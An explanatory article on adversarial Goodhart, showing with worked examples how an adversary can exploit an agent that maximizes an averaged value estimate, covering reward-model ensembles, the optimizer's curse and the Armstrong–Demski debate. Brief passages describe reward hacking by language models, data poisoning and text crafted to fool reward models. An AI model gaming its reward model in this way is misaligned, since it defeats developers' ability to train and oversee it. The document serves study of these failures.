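# How adversaries exploit a known expected-utility estimate

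## What does it mean to act on an average over possible values, and who might exploit it?

Decision theory usually scores an option of uncertain worth by its expected utility, which is the option's value in each possible case, multiplied by the probability of that case and summed over all cases. In most textbook examples, the uncertainty is about facts, such as tomorrow's weather. But an agent can also know exactly what an option will bring about and not know how good that is. This is often true of a trustee acting for somebody else, or a machine whose designers could not write down everything they wanted from it. Such an agent can keep several hypotheses about what is valuable and score each option by its average value across them.

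Once a seller, lobbyist or hacker knows that the agent acts on an average over possible values, they can search for something that scores well on that average but is actually bad. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, call this adversarial Goodhart.

### An average over hypotheses

A hypothesis about value is a rule that gives every option a score. Write Uᵢ(x) for the value of option x if hypothesis i is correct. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, for instance the choices it has seen people make. The revised probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are its posterior, and the posterior-mean estimate of an option is

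V(x) = p₁U₁(x) + p₂U₂(x) + … + pₙUₙ(x).

The agent can compute V(x) but not the true value U(x), which is how good the option is by the standard the agent ought to serve.

Suppose a health agency can pay for either mobile clinics or a new hospital wing. Its analysts do not know whether to measure the benefit in years of life gained, patients treated, or help for the worst off. The wing would draw nurses away from poor districts, so it does badly on the last measure.

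| What counts | Posterior | Clinics | Wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Patients treated | 0.3 | 5 | 8 |
| Help for the worst off | 0.2 | 7 | −4 |

The clinics score 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.9. The wing scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × (−4) = 6.1, so an agency that maximizes V builds the wing. It accepts a 20% chance of doing 11 points worse in exchange for an 80% chance of doing 3 points better. The calculation is valid only if all three hypotheses measure value on the same scale. This matters because doubling the numbers in the last row would reverse the choice.

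A short piece of algebra justifies averaging, even though V need not agree with any single hypothesis. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir consider an observer who watches an expert at work and has to infer what the expert is after. Behaviour rarely settles this. For example, an expert whose preferred action leads back to the same place with probability 0.4, and to each of two other places with probability 0.3, might be after a reward at any of the three. Ramachandran and Amir therefore keep a posterior over reward functions, which are rules for how much each state of the world is worth. They look for the policy (a choice of action for every state) that falls least short, on average, of the best policy for the true reward. They find that it is the policy that would be best if the mean reward function were the true one.

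The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, w · R, where the weights w depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. The expected value of this sum is therefore the weighted sum of the expected rewards, E[w · R] = w · E[R]. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adapts the result to a wider class of problems, including ones with infinitely many states, provided that total reward stays bounded.

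A risk-neutral agent, which cares about the average value and not the spread around it, can replace all its hypotheses with their mean and lose nothing, as long as it learns no more about the reward while it acts. Such an agent needs only the posterior from its observations, as *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows for a known environment. It can forget where the evidence came from, but this makes it vulnerable unless the posterior already reflects who supplied the evidence and why.

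### Reward models as estimates of value

The training of language models gives a score of this kind a practical role. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single number, to reproduce those choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

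P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a one-half probability of being chosen, and if one leads by 2, its probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the reward model to supply the reward in further training of the language model, or to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls the reward model a proxy for human preference, meaning a measurable stand-in that developers optimize in place of what they want.

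A standard reward model is a point estimate, so in the notation above, its users act as though one hypothesis had probability 1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for adding uncertainty estimates to reward models, finds that researchers most often use ensembles. They train several reward models from different random starting points, sometimes on resampled data, then take the mean of the scores as the estimate and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. A more explicitly Bayesian alternative, the Laplace approximation, puts a bell-shaped prior on the parameters of one network and approximates the posterior around the trained values. The full calculation is usually intractable, so researchers tend to apply the method to a small part of the network, such as the last layer.

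The mean of an ensemble of reward models is only loosely a V(x), because its members are whatever the training procedure produces and their equal weights don't reflect anyone's considered probabilities. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as the number n of reward models grows, their mean approaches the expected reward over all training runs at a rate of order 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the bound on the gap. But that expected reward may itself be biased, and adding members doesn't reduce the bias. One source of bias is the raters, who work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Every member trained on their choices can pick up the same fault.

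### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts to use it as a means of control. Scott Garrabrant later separated four ways this happens, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple models of them.

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for favorable noise. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. In the causal kind, the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when a school raises its pupils' marks by rewriting them. In the adversarial kind, another agent with different goals causes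 the relationship to break down.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial kind in two. Both versions involve a regulator, who admits only those states of the world that score above some threshold on a metric, and an agent who knows what the metric is. The first version, adversarial misalignment, is close to what social scientists call Campbell's law: the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more others will corrupt it. The model has two lines:

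M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A · X

G_R is the regulator's goal, and M_R is the regulator's metric, which differs from the goal by an error X. The agent has its own goal, G_A, and picks states by the product M_A.

A small example shows why an agent would select for the product of X and G_A. Let X and G_A each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let G_R be the same everywhere. The agent promotes states in which the product is +1. Half of these are good for it (both factors +1) and half are bad (both −1), so it has gained nothing yet. Then the regulator applies its metric and keeps the states with X = +1. Every state that survives is one the agent wanted, whereas only half would have been without the agent's first move. The agent gains because the regulator's metric includes the error X. In the health agency's notation, G_R is U, M_R is V, and X is the difference V − U. The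 adversary ties its own interests to that difference, so the agency serves those interests when it selects for high V.

In the second version, the cobra effect, the regulator creates the opponent by paying people according to the metric. Their goal becomes whatever they wanted before plus M_R, and they find a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

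*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is far broader than the other three, and that it is defined by agents and their goals, while the regressional and extremal categories are defined by statistics. It is hard to prove that categories defined in such different terms don't overlap or that they cover every case. The critic came to accept the mixed terms as the best realistic option, but still wanted subdivisions for incentives that reward the wrong thing at their maximum; incentives with the right maximum but bad local slopes, such as a tax rate that jumps at a certain income; and corrupted reports, such as inflated company earnings. Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the rest. He also argued that every failure among several agents is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

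That concession settles most of the dispute. Manheim and Garrabrant had already allowed that an adversary may work by worsening regressional failure, creating extremal cases, or interfering causally. The label "adversarial" therefore identifies who causes the failure and why, but not how. This makes the taxonomy untidy, but the division is still useful to somebody who has to defend an estimate, because an opponent who searches for errors can make a rare error common.

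### Three ways in

Manheim later made finer distinctions in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, which lists five ways several agents can spoil one another's optimization. Two of them, accidental steering and failed coordination, need no hostility. The others include an opponent who picks the cases the victim's model handles worst, as a chess engine may choose the opening in which its rival is weakest, and an opponent who fakes or filters the victim's evidence. For an agent that maximizes V(x), such attacks affect the sum in three places.

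The adversary can alter an input so that the agent scores something other than what it will get. If the builder of the hospital wing rewrites the staffing plan to hide the loss of nurses, and the −4 in the table becomes a 4, V rises from 6.1 to 7.7 while U stays the same. The standard case in machine learning is the adversarial example, which NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes as a modified input that closely resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose.

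The adversary can also propose an option or a plan, which requires no tampering. The builder may make an honest offer of the wing, with honest figures, when only the clinics were being considered before. Sophisticated traders do something similar when they draw less informed traders into buying or selling an asset and profit from the price change.

The adversary can also plant data to shift the probabilities. Suppose a campaign of letters persuades the agency to halve its probability for the third hypothesis, from 0.2 to 0.1, with the other two rising in proportion. The wing's lead over the clinics then grows from 0.2 points to 1.6. NIST calls such an attack on a learning system poisoning, where the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data. A company can distort its ratings with invented reviews, but it can also distort them using only real ones. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent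 Goodhart Interactions* notes that it can discourage reviews from the customers most likely to be dissatisfied.

How well these attacks work depends on what the adversary knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit queries and read the results. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they use interfaces built for ordinary users. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. In the health agency example, a white-box attacker has the whole table and can calculate V for any project without submitting it, while a black-box attacker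 submits proposals and sees how they score.

Both labels describe what the attacker knows about the system, not the world, so neither covers knowledge of U, which matters just as much. A builder who has worked in the poor districts may know that the third hypothesis is correct and that the wing is really worth −4, but without knowing V, the builder has to guess which projects will pass. Somebody who knows V but has no idea of U can find projects that will pass but can't tell which of them do harm, though a builder who only wants the contract doesn't need to know that.

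### Damage without an adversary

A maximizer can also make its own estimate unreliable without an adversary, and much of the writing on Goodhart's law concerns that case. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with no strategic interaction or hostile agents. The true value is the sum of two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and resources limit them to combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that can measure only happiness ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If it began with 3 of each, it has lowered the total from 6 to 4.25.

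Noise alone can produce a milder version of this problem. The *AISC team report*, from a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, considers an estimate that is right on average for any option fixed in advance. If an agent picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, because picking the maximum favours positive errors. Reward hacking, in which a language model learns during training to exploit flaws in its reward model, is also a milder case, because the search for flaws is part of the developers' own optimization. An outsider who searches for text that fools the same reward model is an adversary in the full sense.

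Self-inflicted damage and exploitation by an outsider can stem from the same flaw but need different remedies. An agent that damages itself can search less hard, or stop when results get worse. This may not help against an outsider, who does the searching and can bring the agent a single offer. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski therefore assigns the adversarial problem to game theory. He also doubts that an average over imperfect hypotheses is more than another imperfect proxy.

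## When does a correct average protect against choosing badly?

A theorem in favour of averaging counts against Demski's doubt. If an agent's posterior is correct, the option with the highest V(x) is worth V(x) on average, however many options the agent has searched through. Most estimates are less accurate for the option that a search selects.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named and measured the disappointment that comes from picking the highest of several noisy estimates. It occurs even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average for its own option. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate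 averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The gap grows to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

A short argument covers the general case. Write e(x) for the estimate of option x, k for the option with the highest estimate, and b for the option that is truly best. Then

e(k) − U(k) ≥ e(k) − U(b) ≥ e(b) − U(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as k, and the second because k has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more. The average disappointment is zero only if the analyst is certain to pick the best option.

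Three equal options are the worst case, because even a perfect analysis could not tell them apart. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. The original article gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. The curse shrinks much more slowly than they first thought as the true values move apart.

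Errors shared by all the options do less harm than independent ones. If a study of several ways to develop an oil field overestimates the oil in the ground, it overvalues every plan and doesn't give any one plan an undeserved advantage.

### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how the worth of such options varies before anyone has studied them, and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the error in the estimate e is normal with variance σ², the posterior mean is

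V = m + s(e − m), where s = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The factor s lies between 0 and 1, so each estimate shrinks toward the prior mean, and noisier estimates shrink more.

Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1. Then s is one half, so the analyst should halve every estimate. The table gives the average results for searches of different sizes.

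| Options searched | Highest raw estimate | Highest posterior mean | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

An analyst who believes the raw estimates is more disappointed the longer they search. An analyst who halves the estimates gets what they expected every time, and still gains from searching longer.

Here both analysts choose the same option because all the estimates shrink by the same factor. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking them can change the choice. Suppose a health agency knows that its projects are worth 5 on average, with a variance of 1. It hastily estimates one project at 9, with an error variance of 3, and carefully estimates another at 7, with an error variance of 1/3. The first estimate shrinks to 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 6 and the second to 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5, so the agency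 should choose the second project.

Sometimes the analyst does not know how noisy each estimate is. The *AISC team report* considers a case in which true values are uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and a noise level is drawn at random for each option. A moderately high estimate is then evidence of a high true value, but a very high one probably comes from a very noisy option and is only weak evidence of that option's value. As the estimate increases, the posterior mean rises at first and then falls back toward zero, so a correct Bayesian passes over options with extremely high estimates without any special rule against them.

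All this depends on having the right prior, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst should get it. One answer is a hierarchical model, in which the analyst learns about the prior from the options as a group. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's article and the statistician's own, published a year later, both took this approach. In Smith and Winkler's version, each estimate shrinks toward a blend of the analyst's prior mean and the average of all the estimates.

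### The guarantee and its proof

The result does not need normal distributions. Let D be all the data the agent has, so that V(x) = E[U(x) | D], the average of U(x) given those data. The agent may choose by any rule that uses only D and perhaps some independent chance, such as the random numbers in a search program. Then for every option x that it might choose,

E[U(x) | D, x chosen] = V(x).

The proof takes three steps:

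1. Once D is fixed, only the random numbers can affect whether the agent chooses x.
2. Given D, the random numbers carry no information about U. Learning that the agent chose x therefore adds nothing to what D already reveals about its worth, and E[U(x) | D, x chosen] = E[U(x) | D].
3. The right-hand side is V(x) by definition.

The argument does not depend on the number of options or the power of the search. The average surprise over all the data the agent might have received is zero, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves the result in this form. The same reasoning shows that maximizing V is the best use of the data. If another rule picks y where the agent picks x, the expected difference in true value is V(x) − V(y), which cannot be negative.

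Someone who picks the option with the highest score is selecting by score, so they need a calibrated estimate, which is right on average over all the options that receive a given score. A posterior mean is calibrated, so it succeeds where an unbiased estimate, which is right on average over repeated studies of one option with a fixed true value, fails.

The guarantee applies to averages, so a single choice can still go badly. If the health agency's probabilities for the hospital wing are correct, one in five agencies that build such a wing gets −4, and the other four gain enough to make up for it.

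### When the prior is wrong

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises a puzzle about the proof. If the prior is very wide, s is close to 1 and the estimates hardly shrink. The Bayesian then does nearly the same as someone who trusts the raw estimates, yet the theorem seems to protect only the Bayesian.

The theorem averages over the true values as they really occur. If they are widely spread, the noise seldom changes which option comes out on top, and even the raw estimates cause little disappointment. But if the analyst's prior is wider than the real spread, the guarantee fails. Suppose the analyst in the three-option example thinks the true values have variance 9, when it is really 1. The analyst multiplies each estimate by 0.9 instead of 0.5, expects 1.08 from the chosen option and gets 0.60. Four-fifths of the original disappointment remains. People who adopt a vague prior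 in an attempt to be modest make this mistake.

An analyst can get an unbiased forecast without a prior by making two independent estimates of each option, choosing by the first, and using the second to predict the chosen option's value. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they select a model on one set of data and test it on another. The forecast is unbiased because the second estimate's errors did not influence the choice. This corrects the forecast but does not improve the choice. It also stops working if the second estimate influences the selection, as happens when researchers keep trying models until one does well on the test data.

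### Armstrong's case for including all the uncertainty

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues that Goodhart problems often come from leaving out uncertainty that people know they have. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), he imagines 1,005 quantities that people might care about. An AI agent knows that people care about five of them and roughly 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units to invest, with diminishing returns. If it maximizes the average of the five known quantities, it puts 200 units into each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves the other 1,000 at zero.

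Armstrong then has the agent maximize the expected average of all 105 quantities that matter. It now puts a few resources into the unknown ones, but almost none into those he calls stiff, which take 40 times as many resources to raise. This still looks wrong to him, because people lose a great deal if even one important thing is missing. He therefore redefines value as the lowest of the 105 quantities. With 40 stiff quantities, at least one almost certainly matters, so the agent has to raise them all. The agent still simply maximizes expected utility, but its hypotheses now include the fragility of value.

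*All I know is Goodhart* (2019) considers an agent that knows much less. Let P be a proxy and let U = P + W, where W is the unknown error. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel, V equals P, and the agent simply maximizes the proxy. But people usually know that pushing a proxy to its maximum does harm. For example, if a nail factory's proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal, the true value could well be the number of usable nails. The opposite error would make the true value twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody believes. Once the agent rules out such cases, the errors no longer cancel and V differs from P.

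A commenter objected that this knowledge gives the agent reason to reject only the policy that maximizes P. The agent could find another policy that exploits the same flaw and scores almost as well. The objection seems right, unless the agent also knows something about which policies have the same errors.

### Demski's reply

Armstrong (2019) made the strongest form of the claim in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, writing that if people account properly for all their uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all." Demski replied two months later in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He accepts that a mixture of imperfect hypotheses may withstand more optimization than its members do, but sees no reason to expect that it won't eventually break down.

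When the posterior is correct, the theorem gives a reason to trust the average. The hospital wing's estimate of 6.1 matches none of the agency's three hypotheses, but it can still be exactly what such wings are worth on average. Demski's more serious objection is that agents aren't justified in assuming their posterior is correct. Bayesians often make a weaker assumption, called realizability, that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Without it, an agent can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

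Suppose every contractor succeeds on half of its jobs, but the health agency assumes that each one's success rate is either 25% or 75%. One contractor has succeeded on 53 of 100 jobs. Each success triples the odds in favour of the higher rate and each failure divides them by three, so having six more successes than failures multiplies the odds by 3⁶ = 729. If the agency began with even odds, it is now more than 99% sure of the 75% rate. More data will not make it settle on one rate, because the odds will keep swinging between the two. An agency that picks the contractor with the highest V will typically expect about 0.75 but get 0.5.

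Demski contrasts this with a learner that checks its own record. If options it scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth only 0.5 on average, for instance, the learner would lower their scores. He thinks this handles regressional Goodhart better than Bayes' rule does. But it depends on having a record, and the learner has little or none for the extreme options that a powerful search finds.

Even realizability may not be enough. Suppose every hypothesis scores options from 0 to 1, and the true one has posterior probability p. An option that is perfect under the true hypothesis may score only p on average, if the other hypotheses all give it 0. An option that is worthless under the true hypothesis can score 1 − p, if the others all give it 1. With p = 0.4, the agent would choose the worthless option, which scores 0.6, over the perfect one, which scores 0.4. Demski concludes that the true hypothesis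 needs a weight of more than one half to be sure of any consideration. If p is above one half and a perfect option is available, then by the same arithmetic the agent's choice has a true value of at least 2 − 1/p, which is 0.33 for p = 0.6 and 0.89 for p = 0.9.

This is compatible with the theorem. If 0.4 is the correct probability, the other hypotheses are right in 60% of such cases, and the agent should take the gamble. But if 0.4 merely came from a convenient prior, having the true hypothesis on the list doesn't protect the agent from choosing badly.

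### Diminishing returns, and what Demski concedes

Armstrong replied that the threshold of one half applies only if true value is roughly linear in resources. Suppose an agent divides 100 units between two goods, and thinks it 30% likely that only the first matters and 70% likely that only the second does. If value equals the amount spent, the agent gives everything to the second good. If value is the square root of the amount spent, it gives about 15.5 units to the first, which yields 39% of the maximum value from that good, so a hypothesis with well under half the weight still gets substantial consideration.

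Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed but did not want it to be about resources. He preferred to start from the fact that all serious hypotheses must fit the same evidence and so should agree about much. He admitted that this might not be enough. The hypotheses agree mainly about options like those people have already judged, and a search for the highest V may go outside that range, where high values under most hypotheses can outweigh a very low value under another.

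The two were closer on realizability. Armstrong accepted that his approach needs it, and hoped to secure it by defining the right values as whatever a procedure for working out people's preferences produces. If the set of hypotheses covers every possible output of the procedure, it contains the right answer by definition. Demski thought it safer not to assume realizability, partly because people do not exactly have a utility function.

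Demski also conceded that maximizing the average is the best policy if the true utility function comes from the agent's distribution and the distribution covers everything that could count as evidence. Such a distribution would already account for extreme cases and adversaries. But he considers these conditions unrealistic, because the agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any distribution it can compute.

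In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong concedes that Goodhart problems will always remain if the agent's hypotheses leave out a key variable. An AI system whose target includes only world GDP and human survival will give happiness no weight, however it weighs the other two. According to a theorem that Neth discusses, maximizing a score drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level if the agent can always take resources from an omitted feature and use them to raise one that the score includes. Averaging over the hypotheses does not prevent this if they all omit the same feature.

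### The two conditions

The theorem therefore needs a correct posterior, or at least one whose mean is correct for every option the agent might choose. Some mistakes do more damage than others. In Armstrong's 2021 model, a wrong guess about how many variables matter usually does little harm, but treating a necessity as something the agent can trade away can be disastrous. Adding a distribution over the agent's possible errors doesn't solve the problem, because that distribution may be wrong too. The AISC team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law and suspects that adding more levels does not help.

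A correct average also protects the agent only if the selector knows no more than the agent does. The second step of the proof assumes that the choice of x reveals nothing about U(x) beyond what is in D. That holds if the health agency's own staff draw up the shortlist from the agency's data, even if they use a far more powerful search program. It can fail if the builder decides which projects to submit and knows something about the nurses that the agency doesn't. The model with 1,005 quantities doesn't really deal with adversarial agents, according to the reply given to a reader who asked about them.

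## Why does that protection fail when an adversary picks the options?

A correct posterior can still mislead an agent about an option that somebody else chose, because it describes all the options that share certain data rather than the few that an informed outsider would want to offer.

### How an informed choice lowers the true value

Take an option x that scores V(x) on the agent's data D, and let q(u) be the probability that the adversary offers x if its true value is u. The argument has four steps:

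1. The posterior is correct, so options with these data are worth V(x) on average.
2. The adversary knows something about U(x) that D does not contain, so q(u) can vary with u.
3. The adversary gains from options that are worse than they look, so q(u) is higher when u is low.
4. The offered options are therefore weighted toward low true values, and their average lies below V(x).

Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the drop:

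E[U(x) | D, x offered] = V(x) + Cov(U(x), q(U(x)) | D) / P(x offered | D)

The covariance is negative whenever bad options are more likely to be offered than good ones. If the adversary knows nothing beyond D, q is constant, the covariance is zero, and the calibration guarantee holds again.

The normal model from the last section shows how large the loss can be. In that model, true values and errors both have variance 1 and V is half of the raw estimate, so the agent's posterior for any one option has a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71. Suppose K options all score V = 1. If the agent picks one itself, it gets 1 on average, because nothing in its data distinguishes them. An adversary who can see the true values offers the worst one. The last column shows what the agent gets if the adversary has only a hint that has a correlation of one half with the true value among options with the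 same score.

| Options (K) | Agent picks | Adversary sees true values | Adversary has a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1 | −0.77 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.15 |

The agent expects 1 in every row. The loss is 0.71 × r × m, where r is the correlation between what the adversary knows and the true value, and m is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For a given K, halving r halves the loss.

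The adversary doesn't need to wish the agent harm, or even to think about U. A builder may submit whichever project earns the most profit. The last column shows the results if profit and true value have a correlation of −0.5 among projects with the same score. The builder needs no private information beyond its own accounts for the guarantee to fail.

The loss from informed selection depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. With normal distributions the loss looks mild, growing only in proportion to √(log K) when K is large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar dependence on the tail of the error when an agent maximizes a flawed measure without any adversary. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly as the agent pushes the measure up, but with power-law errors, which are far more often extreme, it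 can turn negative. For an example with an adversary, suppose one option in a thousand is a disaster worth −100 that the agent can't detect from its data. An agent that picks for itself loses about 0.1 on average from such disasters, and a correct V already includes that loss. An adversary who can recognize disasters and search 1,000 options has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

### What the adversary has to know

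An adversary who knows only V cannot make a correct posterior wrong. They can withhold better options and offer one that barely passes, but the agent still gets what V predicts. Philip Dawid noted in 1994 that selecting a quantity because of its data does not change its posterior. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated this with simulated trials of ten drugs each. The true effects came from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the measurement errors had variance 4. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate of a drug's true effect is therefore 0.2 times its measured effect. Senn took a random drug from each of 500 trials and the drug with the highest measured effect from each of another 500. The factor in the simulation was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for those with the highest measured effects.

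The result looks less reassuring when the prior is wrong. Senn's simulation treats the drugs as independent, but drugs in one trial often belong to the same chemical class. Suppose the error variance is one half, one drug measures 3, and the other 99 in its class average 1. If the drugs are independent, the posterior mean for the first is 2. If all 100 share one true effect, it is 1.01. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reports a consensus that immunity to selection is an artifact of priors that treat the quantities as independent. That claim is too strong if the agent has seen all the measurements. As Senn notes, once the analyst knows the drug's own result and the average of the others, it makes no difference whether that drug was the highest. When the drugs are dependent, the other drugs' results also matter, and an agent that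 ignores the dependence has the wrong posterior.

An adversary can exploit that mistake. Suppose a seller submits one worthless product under 100 names, and the agent tests each with an error of variance 1, assuming the products are unrelated. The best result averages 2.51, which the agent halves, so it expects about 1.25 from a product worth 0. A correct posterior would pool the tests and put the value near 0. Similarly, the contractor in the earlier example, whose success rate the health agency misjudges, can wait to bid until its successes lead its failures by six, which will eventually happen.

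How much an adversary can gain also depends on the direction of the error. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) proves that an adversary can exploit an agent who overreacts to evidence but not one who underreacts. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5, and evidence should move that probability to 0.7 or 0.3. An agent who overreacts moves to 0.9 or 0.1 instead. The adversary offers a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and costs 4 if it doesn't. At 0.9, the agent expects to gain 0.5 and accepts, but at the correct probability of 0.7 it should expect to lose 0.5.

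An agent that moves its probability only to 0.6 or 0.4 also makes mistakes, but they don't cost it anything on average. If it wrongly accepts a bet against the event after evidence for the event, it also accepts that bet after evidence against the event, where it gains more than it lost. This protection works only if the adversary fixes the bet before the evidence arrives. Otherwise the adversary can wait for evidence that favours the event, then offer a bet that pays 2 if the event doesn't happen and costs 1 if it does. The agent expects to gain 0.2 but loses 0.1 on average.

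An adversary who knows U still has good reason to learn V. Suppose it can choose from 1,000 options drawn from the normal model, and the agent accepts any option with V of at least 1. The worst of the 1,000 is worth about −3.24 on average, but an option that bad would need an error of more than 5 standard deviations to pass, which happens less than once in ten million times. An adversary who knows only U will offer that option and be turned down. One who also knows V can find the roughly 79 options that would pass and offer the worst of them, which is worth about −0.5.

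In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, his original post on the four kinds of failure, Garrabrant notes that an adversary can manipulate a few worlds with extreme scores more easily than all worlds. If an agent takes only the highest score, the adversary therefore knows to concentrate on those few worlds.

But a high standard also helps the agent. If it has already found an option that scores 1.77, the average for the best of 100, only about six of the adversary's 1,000 options score higher. The worst of those six is worth about 1.1 on average. The agent still loses by switching to it, but far less than an agent with no good option of its own would.

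### Why a wide posterior does not help

More doubt does not make the agent safe, because V is an average, and two posteriors with the same average get the same score, however much they differ in width. If 100 options score 1 and each has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, the worst is worth about 0.75. With a standard deviation of 2, the worst is worth about −4. The agent is indifferent between the two groups, but an informed adversary prefers the second because its worst option is worse for the agent.

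Greater doubt makes high scores rarer, since a Bayesian shrinks noisier estimates more. In the normal model with an error variance of 3 instead of 1, only about 23 of the 1,000 options score at least 1, down from 79. But the true values of those 23 vary more widely around their scores, and the worst is still worth about −0.5, so the two effects almost exactly cancel in this example.

The obvious repair is to penalize uncertainty in the estimates. The health agency might subtract half of the posterior standard deviation from each score. Its hypotheses disagree sharply about the hospital wing, so the wing's score falls from 6.1 to 3.6, while the clinics' score falls only from 5.9 to 5.55. The penalty stops the builder because the agency now chooses the clinics.

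Then a manufacturer proposes a screening programme that scores 7 on years of life gained, 7 on patients treated and 7 on help for the worst off. All three figures rest on the same clinical trial, and the manufacturer knows that the trial was faulty and the programme does harm. Because the three scores are equal, the penalty leaves the programme's score at 7, and its lead over the next best project grows from 0.9 to 1.45. The penalty has led the adversary to look for options on which the hypotheses agree but are all wrong, instead of options on which they disagree.

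### Errors that all the hypotheses share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out this problem for a panel of J judges, such as reward models, whose scores are averaged. Each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and a part u of its own, and all the parts are independent. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

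Adding judges reduces how much u, the independent error of each judge, contributes to the average error, but it doesn't reduce c, the error they share. Disagreement between judges depends only on u, so it can't be used to estimate c. If c and u each have variance 0.5, the variance of the average error is 1 with one judge and 0.625 with four, and it stays above 0.5 however many judges are added.

A better statistic would not solve this. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each answer. If we add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, no score changes. The scores would therefore be the same whether the judges were all correct or all wrong by h. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a shared error requires either evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions.

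Search makes the shared error more harmful. If somebody draws K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, that answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset, where v bounds the spread of the average error. This bound assumes that errors still average zero among the candidates proposed at each step, whatever the search has found so far. An adversary who knows h can violate that assumption by proposing only answers for which h is unfavourable.

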